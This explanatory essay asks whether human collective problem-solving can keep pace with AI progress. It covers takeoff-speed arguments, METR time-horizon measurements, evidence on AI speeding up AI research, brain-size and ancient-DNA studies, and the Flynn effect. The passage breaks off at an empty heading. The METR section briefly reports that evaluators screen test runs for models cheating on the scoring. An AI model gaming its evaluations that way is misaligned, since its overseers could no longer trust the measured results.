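# Can human collective problem-solving keep pace with AI progress that takes decades?

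## What it would mean to keep pace with AI over decades

Collective problem-solving is what a group or society can work out and carry through using its members, tools and institutions. It has grown enormously since people began to farm about ten thousand years ago. No society of that time could have designed a vaccine, forecast next week's weather or run a pension system for millions of strangers. Yet human brains may be much the same now as they were then. If so, most of the gain came from larger numbers of people in contact with one another, better tools, organised inquiry, and institutions that can coordinate large projects.

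Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems already outperform skilled people at well-defined work such as programming. These systems improve within months, while schools, ministries and courts take years to change. If AI improved steadily over several decades, human societies would have time to improve too. Whether they could keep pace depends a good deal on what "keeping pace" means and which decades are being considered.

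### Matching, checking and absorbing

In the strictest sense, keeping pace means that people working together can do whatever AI can do. Chess players have fallen short of this standard since the 1990s, and nobody expects them to meet it again. People were still better than AI at designing tests for AI systems in November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had models design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

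Keeping pace can also mean being able to tell whether an AI's work is right and to fix it when it is wrong, even if people could not produce the work themselves. METR does this kind of checking when it measures a model. It launches about a thousand runs, which in theory take a day. Software and staff look for runs in which the model cheated on the scoring, and several reviewers then examine the suspicious ones. With set-up and restarts, the process takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR keeps pace in this sense as long as the reviewers catch the cheating and new models do not arrive faster than the staff can test them. The second condition is already hard to meet. In May 2026 the page listed three recent models without a measurement, and METR warns that its limited capacity leaves gaps.

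In the loosest sense, a society keeps pace with AI if it can absorb it, meaning that its labour market, laws and public services adjust to the effects before the damage becomes unmanageable, whether or not anyone can match the systems or check their work. A bookkeeper who loses her job to software and finds a comparable one within a year is a small example. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites the China Shock, the surge of Chinese imports that hit American manufacturing towns, as a case where, some economists argue, faster change did more harm.

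A society can fail to match AI and still absorb its progress well, as chess players have. Collective problem-solving is defined to include tools, so if AI counts as one more tool, a society that owns AI matches it automatically and the comparison is empty. The comparison becomes meaningful again once people rely on results they could not have reached themselves and cannot inspect, which is why checking matters more as AI systems get stronger.

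### Which "slow", and which decades

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Takeoff, in his usage, is the passage from human-level machine intelligence to machines that are radically superintelligent. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of the relevant chapter for an online reading group, gives the simple equation behind his reasoning:

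rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making an AI system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expects optimization power to rise once AI reaches human level, at first because money and attention pour in and later, after a point he calls crossover, because most of the effort comes from the AI itself. He also thinks recalcitrance is likely to decline. He therefore considers a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, though he does not rule out a slow one. The summary's author finds this unpersuasive because the argument is weak for the period before crossover. It requires heavy investment either to produce explosive growth by itself or to bring crossover close, and it is not clear why investment would do either.

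Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, uses "slow" differently. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argues for a slow takeoff on the grounds that somebody will build a slightly worse version of a very powerful system before anybody builds the system itself. He defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, against roughly 3 percent today, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would bring faster growth than the world economy has ever had. He expects the gap between very powerful and incredibly powerful AI to last years, which Bostrom would class as moderate.

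Christiano's version rules out a sudden jump, but it doesn't guarantee much time. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this to Mount Everest, whose slope is continuous but too steep to ski. The post discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who estimates that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and that significantly superhuman systems would follow within another year. World output may also give little warning, so gradual progress in the laboratory could come as a shock to everyone else. The post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a small part that AI drives and a large part that it doesn't. The small part can grow steadily for years without much effect on the total, but total output shoots up once the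 small part outweighs the rest.

"Over decades" is also ambiguous. It can describe the progress made since AI research began in the 1950s. Societies have coped with those seventy years of progress, but this is only weakly reassuring because AI systems were far below people in most fields for nearly all of that time. The phrase can also describe the time from now until human-level AI, which most forecasts try to estimate, or the takeoff from human level to far above it. Only a slow takeoff would give people decades alongside machines that rival them in every field. A long approach to human level does not guarantee a slow takeoff, since forty years of gradual progress could end in a takeoff of eighteen months.

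### Humanity as a moving yardstick

A society whose joint problem-solving grew far enough would become what Bostrom calls a collective superintelligence, a system of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any present-day collective, or any other thinking system, across many general domains. According to *Superintelligence 5*, the reading group's summary of the preceding chapter, a society gets closer to this by adding minds or organising them better. Such a system does best on work that people can divide and do in parallel. Ten people looking for the same fact online will find it only a little sooner than one person, whereas one person working ten times as fast would need a tenth of the time. Some tasks may need a better mind rather than more minds or faster ones. Bostrom calls this quality superintelligence and compares it to the difference between humans and other animals.

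He also holds that humanity's collective intelligence has grown by very large factors, first during prehistory and again during recorded history. He thinks present-day humanity could seem close to a superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene, the ice-age epoch that ended shortly before farming began. It doesn't meet his definition because he ties the threshold to the performance of the early twenty-first century.

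Whether people keep pace with AI depends on which humanity it is compared with. Suppose that in 2070 an AI system vastly outperforms the humanity of 2014. It is a superintelligence on Bostrom's definition, which sets a fixed threshold. Whether it has left people behind depends on how it compares with the humanity of 2070, which will have had more than fifty years to add minds, tools and better organisation. If AI progress takes three years, the two baselines hardly differ and the distinction can be ignored, but if it takes fifty, a system could cross the threshold and still be no match for the society around it.

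Whether humans keep pace therefore depends as much on how fast their problem-solving improves as on how fast AI does. Bostrom thinks organisations are very hard to improve, because a vast amount of effort already goes into improving them and the world still becomes only a couple of percent more productive each year. At 2 percent a year, productivity grows by a factor of 1.8 in thirty years. Productivity is a crude proxy for problem-solving, and later generations may find better methods of improvement, but a gain of that size would match only very slow AI progress. The common argument that a slow takeoff leaves time to adapt is mostly about absorbing the changes AI brings, which does not require humans to improve as fast as AI.

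### How fast AI is moving in late 2026

The best-known measure of pace is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a given AI model completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person takes to finish the task. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents the latest results, which include much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human work week, doubling about every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, though they fit the doubling time of about four months that Newsroom America gives for METR's earlier plot.

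If the length of tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow from a 40-hour work week to a forty-year working life in a little over three years. A working life is about 80,000 hours, 2,000 times as long as a work week, so the growth would take eleven doublings. For those doublings to take thirty years, each would have to take about 33 months, nine times as long as now. Nobody has a test with tasks as long as a working life, so this calculation illustrates the gap between the trend and the assumption that progress takes decades, and is not a forecast of what models will do in 2030.

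The measure has limits, and METR is frank about them. A horizon of one week does not mean that a model can do any week of a professional's work:

- The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by orders of magnitude.
- The human comparison is closer to a new hire or a freelancer than to someone who knows the project.
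- The tasks are self-contained and a program can score them. When METR judged the output as a whole instead, performance dropped substantially.

Long time horizons are also hard to measure. In May 2026 METR called all estimates above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had. Even shorter estimates depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its task collection for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and that for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent. In the November update, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments and remained weaker at judgment than at coding.

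A second yardstick, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the company Anthropic, scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues use this index to ask whether AI progress has begun to feed itself. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI systems suffice to speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers or computing power. In their model this happens when the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

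| Quantity | Value they use |
|---|---|
| Return to research: growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by growth in research effort | about 1, since both have roughly tripled each year |
| Gain in research effort from one more ECI point | unknown |
| ECI points gained per unit of (log) algorithmic efficiency | about 6.5 |

Algorithmic efficiency here means getting the same capability from less training computation. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each additional ECI point has to make AI research about 15 percent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, assuming that the gain was near zero when Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared. Spread over 16 ECI points, this is about 9 percent per point. They conclude that the acceleration was not self-sustaining over that period, but add that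 the return per point has probably been rising.

The margin is smaller than it looks. One estimate in their own table has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. Changing only that figure lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, which the observed 9 percent exceeds. Other corrections push the opposite way. The fourfold gain is very likely too high, as they acknowledge, and research effort has probably grown faster than they assume now that laboratories spend so much computing power on AI coding. "Probably not yet" is a reasonable verdict for September 2026, but nobody outside the companies can check the inputs behind it.

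Newer evidence comes from one of those companies, Anthropic, where METR staff worked from August to October 2026. Anthropic gave them data on training, computing power and the results of unreleased models, and let them interview its staff. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports METR's main finding that, on well-defined tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and attributed around 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, a figure it called very uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders have to take METR's judgment largely on trust. The finding also doesn't show what would happen if staff and computing power stopped growing,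 which is the question Cunningham and colleagues ask, because both may still be growing at Anthropic.

### What forecasters make of it

Forecasters interpret this evidence very differently. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi notes that a twofold speedup is several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which AI automates its own research within a few years. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The speedup surprised people who follow the subject closely, including the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

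In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam says he thinks forecasters rely on the wrong charts, and he compares those charts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could handle at an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. Four months is a short period, but his objection concerns a gap that METR also acknowledges, between clean test tasks and messy work. Naam and the forecasters could both be right. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising an algorithm against a measurable target, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs, and they think a near-term acceleration is more likely in the narrow ones.

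Surveys of experts still give later dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report largely drafted by language models under human review, describes the most recent large survey of AI researchers. The survey's median date for machines that outperform humans at every task is 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey from the year before. But the answers date from 2023, and rewording the question can shift them by ten to fifteen years. Prediction markets and models based on computing power give central estimates in the 2030s. If the median expert is right, human-level AI could still be two decades away, but that doesn't settle how long the takeoff after it would last.

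Progress could also slow down. Cunningham and colleagues list shortages of electricity, capital and data as possible causes, along with experiments that need more chips than anyone can supply. Political opposition may also slow progress. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A ninefold slowdown in METR's trend would take much more than these cancellations, though several of these limits could take effect at once.

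Adoption seems the part of AI progress most likely to take decades. In the survey with a forecast of 2047 for machines better than people at every task, the median forecast for the full automation of labour was 2116. Part of this 69-year gap must come from the wording, since the two events sound so alike. Part of it is presumably a real delay, because firms have to buy the systems, regulators have to permit them and customers have to accept them. A long delay would help a society absorb AI, but it would be much less help to the people who check the work of the most advanced systems, because the laboratories use those systems first.

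## Whether individual minds have changed since farming began

Population growth, tools and institutions can explain nearly all of the growth in collective problem-solving only if individual minds have changed little since farming began. If minds have improved a great deal, biological change caused part of that growth and might cause more.

Nobody can directly measure whether individual minds have changed since farming began. Intelligence tests date from the early twentieth century and rely on habits people learn at school, such as reading and working against the clock. A farmer from 6000 BC would do badly on one for reasons unrelated to her intelligence. Tools and buildings survive from her time, but they reflect what a society had accumulated over generations, so judging its members by them would assume that societies with better tools have more intelligent people.

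The remaining evidence comes from skeletons. A skull shows how large the brain was, but not how it was wired. DNA from old skeletons shows which genetic variants people carried, and researchers can check how those variants relate to test scores in people alive today. Using either proxy means assuming that a link observed in modern populations also held thousands of years ago.

### Brain size

Human brains nearly quadrupled in volume after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees about six million years ago. Many anthropologists think that brains have shrunk since the last ice age, but they disagree about when. In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?* (2021), DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues tried to date the decrease. They collected 985 published measurements of the space inside the skull, from ten million years of apes and humans, and ran a change-point analysis, which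 fits connected straight lines to the volumes over time and estimates the dates at which the slope changes.

They estimated that the rate of growth changed about 2.1 and 1.5 million years ago, and that a decline began only 3,000 years ago, with a 95 percent interval of 1,000 to 5,000 years. The estimated decline is steep, at about 11 percent over 3,000 years, although the standard error is nearly 40 percent of the estimated slope.

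They use the late date to reject several earlier explanations. Human bodies also became smaller, but that began around 50,000 years ago, and the loss of about five kilograms of body weight would explain a loss of only 22 millilitres of brain volume, less than a fifth of the total. Others argue that people domesticated themselves by excluding the most aggressive individuals, but they date this to at least 80,000 years ago.

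DeSilva and his co-authors suggest that large societies led to smaller brains because their members could store and share information and leave some of the thinking to others. Brains use a lot of energy, so smaller ones could evolve once groups made good decisions together. They cite ants as support, since some species have smaller brains in more complex colonies. If they are right, collective problem-solving both outgrew individual ability and partly replaced it. The evidence is thin, though. They acknowledge that change points don't show causes and that ant brains differ greatly from human ones.

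Villmoare and Grabowski (2022) soon challenged the date in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction in brain size?* (The Holocene is the period since the last ice age.) They pointed out that only 23 of the skulls come from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, the period that matters most, and that those 23 come from places as far apart as Algeria, England, Mali and China. More than half of all the specimens, 578 by their count, are grouped at a single date, 100 years ago. Of these, 165 belonged to Australian hunter-gatherers, an odd sample for testing an explanation based on complex societies. Farming and states also arose at different times in different regions, so their effects on the brain should appear at different dates.

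Such a lopsided sample violates the statistical assumptions of change-point analysis. Villmoare and Grabowski therefore kept only modern humans and averaged the skulls within each century, so that the many skulls from the most recent century counted as a single data point. They found no change point near 3,000 years ago, either over the last 300,000 years (p = 0.74) or over the last 30,000 (p = 0.26). They also found none in the original data when they applied a significance test that the 2021 paper had not reported (p = 0.62). They concluded that human brain size has stayed remarkably stable for 300,000 years.

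DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues (2023), in *Human brains have shrunk*, replied that the fall in brain size itself was well established. They list 19 studies from roughly the past ninety years that found a loss, averaging 8.5 percent. They also cite the anatomist Maciej Henneberg, who examined data on more than 14,000 skulls and put the loss at 100 to 150 millilitres, most of it in the last 3,000 years. They thought averaging by century was a mistake, because a single unusual skull from a poorly sampled century then counts as much as hundreds from a well-sampled one.

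They conceded that they had too few skulls from the critical period and added 15. They also dropped a large nineteenth-century American collection with a racist history. In the revised data, people who lived between 300,000 and 11,700 years ago had an average brain volume of 1,458 millilitres, compared with roughly 1,300 to 1,350 today, depending on the modern sample.

This comparison is good evidence that brains are smaller now than they were in the ice age. Villmoare and Grabowski's null result is weaker evidence of stability, since averages over sparsely sampled centuries could easily hide an 8 percent fall. But comparing the two ends of the period doesn't show when brains shrank, and the explanation based on complex societies depends on the date. If brains began to shrink 10,000 or 20,000 years ago, smaller bodies become a plausible cause again. DeSilva and colleagues themselves mention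 that bodies shrank in the Holocene and that cattle, horses and pigs also lost brain volume in the last 10,000 years.

Even a well-dated fall in brain volume would reveal little about ability. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* (Saniotis, Grantham and colleagues, 2020), an opinion article, argues against using brain size as a measure of intelligence and cites a 1996 review. In that review, the correlation between brain size and test scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.35 and averaged 0.21. At that average, brain size accounts for less than 5 percent of the variation in scores (0.21 squared is about 0.044).

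A loss of 100 to 150 millilitres is about one standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people differ. If a correlation of 0.21 is taken at face value, that loss would lower average test scores by 0.21 SD, or about three IQ points, since one SD on an IQ test is 15 points.

Even that modest figure may be wrong, because the correlation comes from comparing people who live at the same time. Some of it probably reflects living conditions, since children who grow up in better circumstances tend to be taller, have larger heads and get more schooling. Two groups can also differ in average brain volume without differing in ability. Saniotis and colleagues note that women's brains are on average about 150 millilitres smaller than men's, a gap as large as the whole supposed Holocene decline, with no matching gap in aptitude scores.

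Saniotis and colleagues add that writing, formal mathematics and science all appeared while brains were shrinking. But these achievements may show only that societies had more people and better tools. Their alternative, that brain chemistry matters more than size, relies partly on a speculative reconstruction of prehistoric dopamine levels.

### Separating selection from migration in ancient DNA

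Genes provide more direct evidence on the same question. Geneticists have compared the DNA of hundreds of thousands of living people with their test results, incomes and years of schooling, and found thousands of variants that are each associated with a tiny difference in one of these traits. To calculate a person's polygenic score for a trait, they count the copies of each variant the person carries, multiply each count by the size of that variant's association with the trait, and add up the results. They can also calculate a score for a skeleton if it contains enough DNA.

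Kuijpers, Domínguez-Andrés and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans*, compared genetic scores for 827 ancient Europeans and 250 modern ones. Scores for intelligence and schooling stagnated or fell slightly before farming arrived and rose afterwards. This trend does not show that selection favoured the variants, because migration could also have caused it. Farmers from southwest Asia moved into Europe, and herders from the eastern steppe followed in the Bronze Age. If the newcomers carried different variants, the average score would change even if those variants had no effect on how many children people had.

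Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, developed a method to deal with this problem. It works in four steps:

1. They assembled genomes from 15,836 ancient people who lived in Europe and neighbouring regions over the last 18,000 years. They added 6,438 modern people for comparison.
2. They calculated how genetically similar each person is to every other. These similarities carry the traces of migration and mixture, and of genetic drift, the random change in how common a variant is.
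3. For each of 9.7 million variants, they used the similarities to predict how common it should be in each group of people.
4. They tested whether knowing when people lived improved the prediction. If it did, the variant had become steadily more or less common in a way that ancestry alone could not explain, which is the pattern that selection produces.

The model behind steps 3 and 4 is a regression. If p is the frequency of a variant in a population, then

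ln(p / (1 − p)) = constant + s × time + ancestry term

where s is the selection coefficient, a measure of how strongly selection favours the variant. The ancestry term lets related people resemble one another for reasons that have nothing to do with selection. Suppose a variant spread through Europe only because farmers brought it. People with the same amount of farmer ancestry should then carry it about equally often whether they lived 7,000 or 3,000 years ago, and s should be close to zero. If the later people carry it more often than the earlier ones, s is positive.

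The raw test gave too many positive results, so Akbari and colleagues recalibrated it. They reasoned that variants under real selection should affect the body, and so should turn up more often in studies of living people. As the selection signal grew stronger, the share of variants with known associations rose and then levelled off. They set the significance threshold where the share levelled off, at 8.2 standard errors instead of the usual 5.5 or so. Their computer simulations of European history without this kind of selection did not reproduce the pattern.

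In total, 479 places in the genome passed the threshold, many of them related to immunity. But selection in a consistent direction accounts for only about 2 percent of the changes in the frequency of genetic variants.

For traits such as height or test performance, they gave each ancient person a polygenic score and fitted a trend over time with the same kind of correction for ancestry. Without the correction, height scores appeared to change over time with very high statistical significance (p = 7 × 10⁻¹⁵⁹), but the corrected trend was indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.21). Kuijpers and colleagues had reported rising height scores after the start of farming, so the rise they reported in intelligence scores also needed a stricter test.

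### What changed, and when

The trend in intelligence survived that test. Akbari and colleagues give the changes in SDs of each score, as it varies among people today, per ten thousand years:

| Score, by the trait it predicts today | Change per ten thousand years (SD) |
|---|---|
| Intelligence-test results | +0.74 ± 0.12 |
| Household income | +1.12 ± 0.12 |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 ± 0.13 |
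| Schizophrenia | −0.74 ± 0.12 |
| Body fat percentage | −1.04 ± 0.13 |
| Light skin | +1.80 ± 0.10 |

A handful of genes produce most of the change in skin colour, whereas the trends in the first three rows of the table depend on many places in the genome. Akbari and colleagues had to remove between 449 and 1,056 of these places before the trends lost significance. The evidence therefore consists of many weak signals that point the same way, and a small uncorrected bias in each could add up to a false trend.

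They ran two checks against this, which they describe in most detail for years of schooling, where they had the most data. In the first, they replaced the associations measured in Europeans with associations measured in East Asians. Migration in East Asia was unconnected to migration in ancient Europe, so a bias from European ancestry should disappear. The trend remained, with p-values between 7 × 10⁻⁵ and 4 × 10⁻¹².

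The second check used associations from family studies, which can separate the effects of a person's own genes from those of the surroundings their parents provide. The trend appeared again, but only weakly, with p-values of 0.015 to 0.029. Weak results are unsurprising because family studies are still small, but these studies are also the best protection against bias. The evidence that some selection took place is therefore fairly strong, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

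Casten, Koomar and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans*, found a similar rise in a score for general cognitive performance among 3,244 ancient West Eurasians. This is only partial confirmation, because they used a public collection of ancient genomes maintained by the laboratory behind the Akbari study.

They also calculated a separate score from stretches of DNA that changed quickly in human ancestors before the split from Neanderthals. In children today, this score correlates with spoken-language ability but not with non-verbal intelligence. It has stayed flat for about 20,000 years. If it measures what they think it does, the genetic basis of language was in place long before farming.

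Akbari and colleagues found no sign of selection on the score for brain volume. If evolution had shrunk brains because societies took over part of the thinking, the variants associated with larger brains should have become rarer. The result does not support this idea, but it does not rule it out either, because the test covers one region and captures only part of the genetic influence on volume. The score also would not show a fall in brain volume caused by poorer food or more disease.

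The timing may matter most for the larger question. The trends in test results, income and schooling occurred mostly before about 2,000 years ago, then approached zero. Kuijpers and colleagues did find a jump between their later ancient samples and modern ones, but they note that the poorer quality of ancient DNA could explain part of it. Printing, vaccines, weather forecasting and most of modern science appeared after the trends had faded, so earlier selection on minds cannot account for the fastest growth in what societies can do, at least in the region with the best data.

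### What a higher score means

The rise of 0.74 SD is in the score, not in ability, so it does not show that the average person today is 11 IQ points above the average person of ten thousand years ago. The score is an imperfect predictor of ability even among living people. In the 350 American children whom Casten and colleagues studied, the general score had a correlation of 0.22 with performance at repeating sentences. With that correlation, a rise of 0.74 SD in the score would go with a rise of about 0.16 SD in performance, or roughly two and a half points on an IQ-like scale.

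The true change could also be larger. If selection favoured mental ability itself, it would have favoured helpful variants that the score leaves out. Or ability may not have changed at all, if the score rose for some other reason.

Akbari and colleagues take that last possibility seriously. Nobody could have measured test results, household income or years of schooling in the preliterate societies where most of the selection took place. The variants that raise these scores overlap heavily with variants that lower the risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection may have favoured a healthier metabolism and made the others more common as a side effect. Akbari and colleagues also split the schooling score into a part related to cognition and a part related to other qualities that help at school, but both parts had risen and the researchers could not tell the two trends apart. More generally, Dutchen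 (2026) notes in *Massive Ancient-DNA Study Reveals Natural Selection Has Accelerated in Recent Human Evolution* that it is not yet clear what advantage each of the selected genes gave in prehistory.

The anthropologist John Hawks welcomes the study's main result but is more sceptical about the scores. The new data support the argument he and his collaborators made in 2007 that human evolution had sped up. In *How human evolution has been speeding up*, Hawks warns that most scores rely on variants that are only near the ones that affect the trait. Which variants are inherited together differs between populations and changes over time, so a score that works in modern Britain may work badly for a Bronze Age village. He also points out that the method assumes constant selection and will miss cases in which selection changed strength or direction.

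In his own account of the period, he gives more weight to people who chose to live in growing societies and make them work. Any variants even slightly linked to those choices would have spread too. Such variants could correlate with schooling today without improving anyone's reasoning.

Scores can give strange results when researchers apply them to distant populations. In a study by Casten and colleagues, ten Neanderthals and Denisovans (another extinct human group) had higher language-related scores than modern people, but their general cognitive scores were about three standard deviations lower. Casten and colleagues urge caution with both results, and few researchers would conclude from the first that Neanderthals were better at language than we are.

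Ability also depends on more than genes. Skeletons of early European farmers show signs of poor nutrition, and malnourished children tend not to reach their full potential. So the scores could have risen for thousands of years while the people carrying the variants did no better, or even worse, at the tasks they faced.

The data show how scores changed over time in one region, West Eurasia, so they cannot be used to rank populations or to tell whether people elsewhere changed more, less or in the same way. The East Asian check does not compare Europeans with East Asians either, since it only uses associations from East Asian studies to re-examine European remains. Hawks mentions a preprint that applied the same method to about 1,800 ancient genomes from East Asia and found a similar pattern of selection in general, though with far fewer detectable variants. Comparable data from Africa will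 be hard to obtain because DNA decays faster in warm climates. Even with larger collections, average scores would not be comparable between populations, because differences in ancestry can produce differences in scores without any difference in the trait.

### The case for decline

Gerald Crabtree, a biologist at Stanford University, has proposed that human intelligence has fallen since people settled down to farm. In a pair of essays in *Trends in Genetics* in 2013, he estimated that normal intellectual and emotional life depends on 2,000 to 5,000 genes, so many that new mutations will keep damaging some of them. He argued that selection removed these mutations efficiently among hunter-gatherers, for whom an error of judgment could be fatal. In dense farming settlements, he argued, neighbours could make up for such errors, and resistance to disease became more important. He estimated that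 everyone has acquired at least two harmful mutations of this kind over the last 3,000 years.

Other geneticists objected that selection can remove these mutations without acting on intelligence. A mutation that disrupts brain development will often harm health or fertility too, so people who carry it will tend to have fewer children even if survival no longer depends on intelligence. The number of harmful mutations would then level off when selection removes them as fast as they arise. Crabtree had also only calculated what should happen if selection had weakened enough, and had not measured a decline.

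The rise in polygenic scores seen in ancient DNA is evidence against Crabtree's prediction, but it does not settle whether he is right. The scores consist mostly of common variants, many of them very old, and largely miss the recent, rare mutations that concern him. In principle, common variants could have shifted in a favourable direction while harmful rare mutations accumulated, but so far there is no good evidence that this happened.

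The evidence is firmer for a recent reversal in Iceland. Akbari and colleagues cite earlier research which found that selection there lowered the score that predicts years of schooling over the last century. Icelanders with higher scores had fewer children on average, presumably because of modern choices about education and family size. This has nothing to do with accumulating mutations, so it does not support Crabtree, but it shows that selection can change direction within a few generations. Over the same century, Icelanders came to spend far longer at school even though their average score fell slightly.

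### From millennia to decades

For the comparison with AI, the speed of these changes matters more than their direction. Akbari and colleagues assume 29 years per generation, so the calculation is short:

10,000 years / 29 years = about 345 generations

0.74 SD / 345 = about 0.002 SD of the score per generation

If an SD of the score equals an SD of ability, which is probably too generous, the gain is 0.03 IQ points per generation. If the score captured only a tenth of the real change, the gain would be 0.3 points, still much less than one person's result varies between two sittings of the same test. Over the same 29 years, an AI trend that doubled every 33 months, the slow pace considered earlier for METR's time horizon, would double more than ten times.

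A reversal like the one in Iceland makes no practical difference either. The schooling score rose by 0.63 SD in ten thousand years. If it now fell twenty times as fast, the average score would drop by less than 0.04 SD in thirty years, and a change in schools or childhood health could easily outweigh that.

Natural selection can also affect few people in that time, because it acts through births and deaths, and most of the adults of the 2050s are already alive. Their genes will not change, whichever account of the last ten thousand years is correct. Any sizeable gain in individual ability over a few decades would have to come from something faster, such as embryo selection or the improvements in schooling and health that may explain the rise in test scores during the twentieth century.

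## How much individual ability can rise within a few decades

Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points per decade for much of the twentieth century, hundreds of times faster than the genetic trend seen in ancient DNA. James Flynn documented this rise, now known as the Flynn effect, in the 1980s. Its speed shows that a population's test performance can change a great deal within one lifetime without genetic change. It is less clear whether people also became better at solving problems outside tests. In several rich countries, the rise has stopped.

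### The rise in test scores

Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, combined 271 samples from 31 countries, with almost four million people tested between 1909 and 2013. The gains differed by type of test:

| Type of test | Typical task | Gain per year (IQ points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid | Continue a series of numbers or shapes | 0.41 |
| Spatial | Recognise a rotated object | 0.30 |
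| Full-scale | A mixture of tasks | 0.28 |
| Crystallized | Define words, recall facts | 0.21 |

The full-scale gains add up to nearly 30 points. Taken literally, they imply that the average person of 1909 would score about 70 today, roughly where doctors begin to consider a diagnosis of intellectual disability. That generation ran railways and built power stations, so not everything people mean by intelligence can have risen as much as the scores did.

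The pace of the rise also varied. Full-scale scores rose 7.2 points per decade from the 1920s to the mid-1930s, then 2.1 until 1947, 3.0 until 1976 and 2.3 after that. Scores on knowledge tests hardly changed after 1987.

Many proposed causes don't match when or where scores rose. Television and computers can't explain gains that were largest before most people had either, or the steep rise in rural Kenya between 1984 and 1998. Smaller families are a poor explanation because since 1960 scores have risen faster where birth rates were higher. More marriages between people from distant places could account for at most about three points in fifty years. People have become more willing to guess on multiple-choice tests, which explains part of the gain, but scores also rose on vocabulary tests that leave little room for guessing.

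Better schooling, better food and less infectious disease are stronger candidates, although none of them explains everything. Schooling, for example, should improve knowledge most, but the largest gains came on tests that require almost no knowledge. Pietschnig and Voracek favour a combination of causes. They argue that as life became safer and healthier, people grew up more slowly and parents invested more in each child, while a more stimulating society amplified the gains. Their account also gives a role to smaller families, which their own data do not support.

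Most of the likelier causes of the rise can produce only a one-time gain. Once a country feeds its children properly, treats their infections and keeps nearly all of them in school until 18, it has little more to gain from these measures. This would explain why the rise slowed in rich countries, and it suggests that poorer countries still have more room to improve.

### Did general ability rise?

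People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this tendency with a statistical factor called g, for general ability. If the Flynn effect were a rise in g, the gains should be largest on the tests most closely tied to g. Pietschnig and Voracek found smaller gains on those tests.

In *To g or Not to g?* (2026), Giangrande, Womack and colleagues examined the same question in 1,187 American twins tested repeatedly between 1957 and 1999. Overall scores rose by about three points per decade. On eight of the eleven subtests, however, the change was larger or smaller than the subtest's link to g would predict. Scores on tasks with pictures and patterns generally rose more, and vocabulary scores rose less. The evidence is not decisive, because their model, which assumes a single general factor, fits the data poorly by some of the usual measures.

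Some psychologists call such gains "hollow" because they don't follow g exactly. Giangrande and colleagues reply that the damage from iodine deficiency or a brain injury doesn't either, and nobody dismisses that damage. Their reply seems right, because a population that reasons better about abstract patterns has gained something useful for science and engineering, even if its vocabulary is no larger.

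The links between abilities may also be weakening. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* found that they weakened in Austria between 2005 and 2018, while average scores rose. *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold* (2024) attributes some of the recent falls in scores to the same weakening, and suggests that people's abilities have become more specialised. Specialisation need not harm collective problem-solving, because a chemist and a statistician who work together don't each have to be good at both jobs.

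### Where scores have fallen

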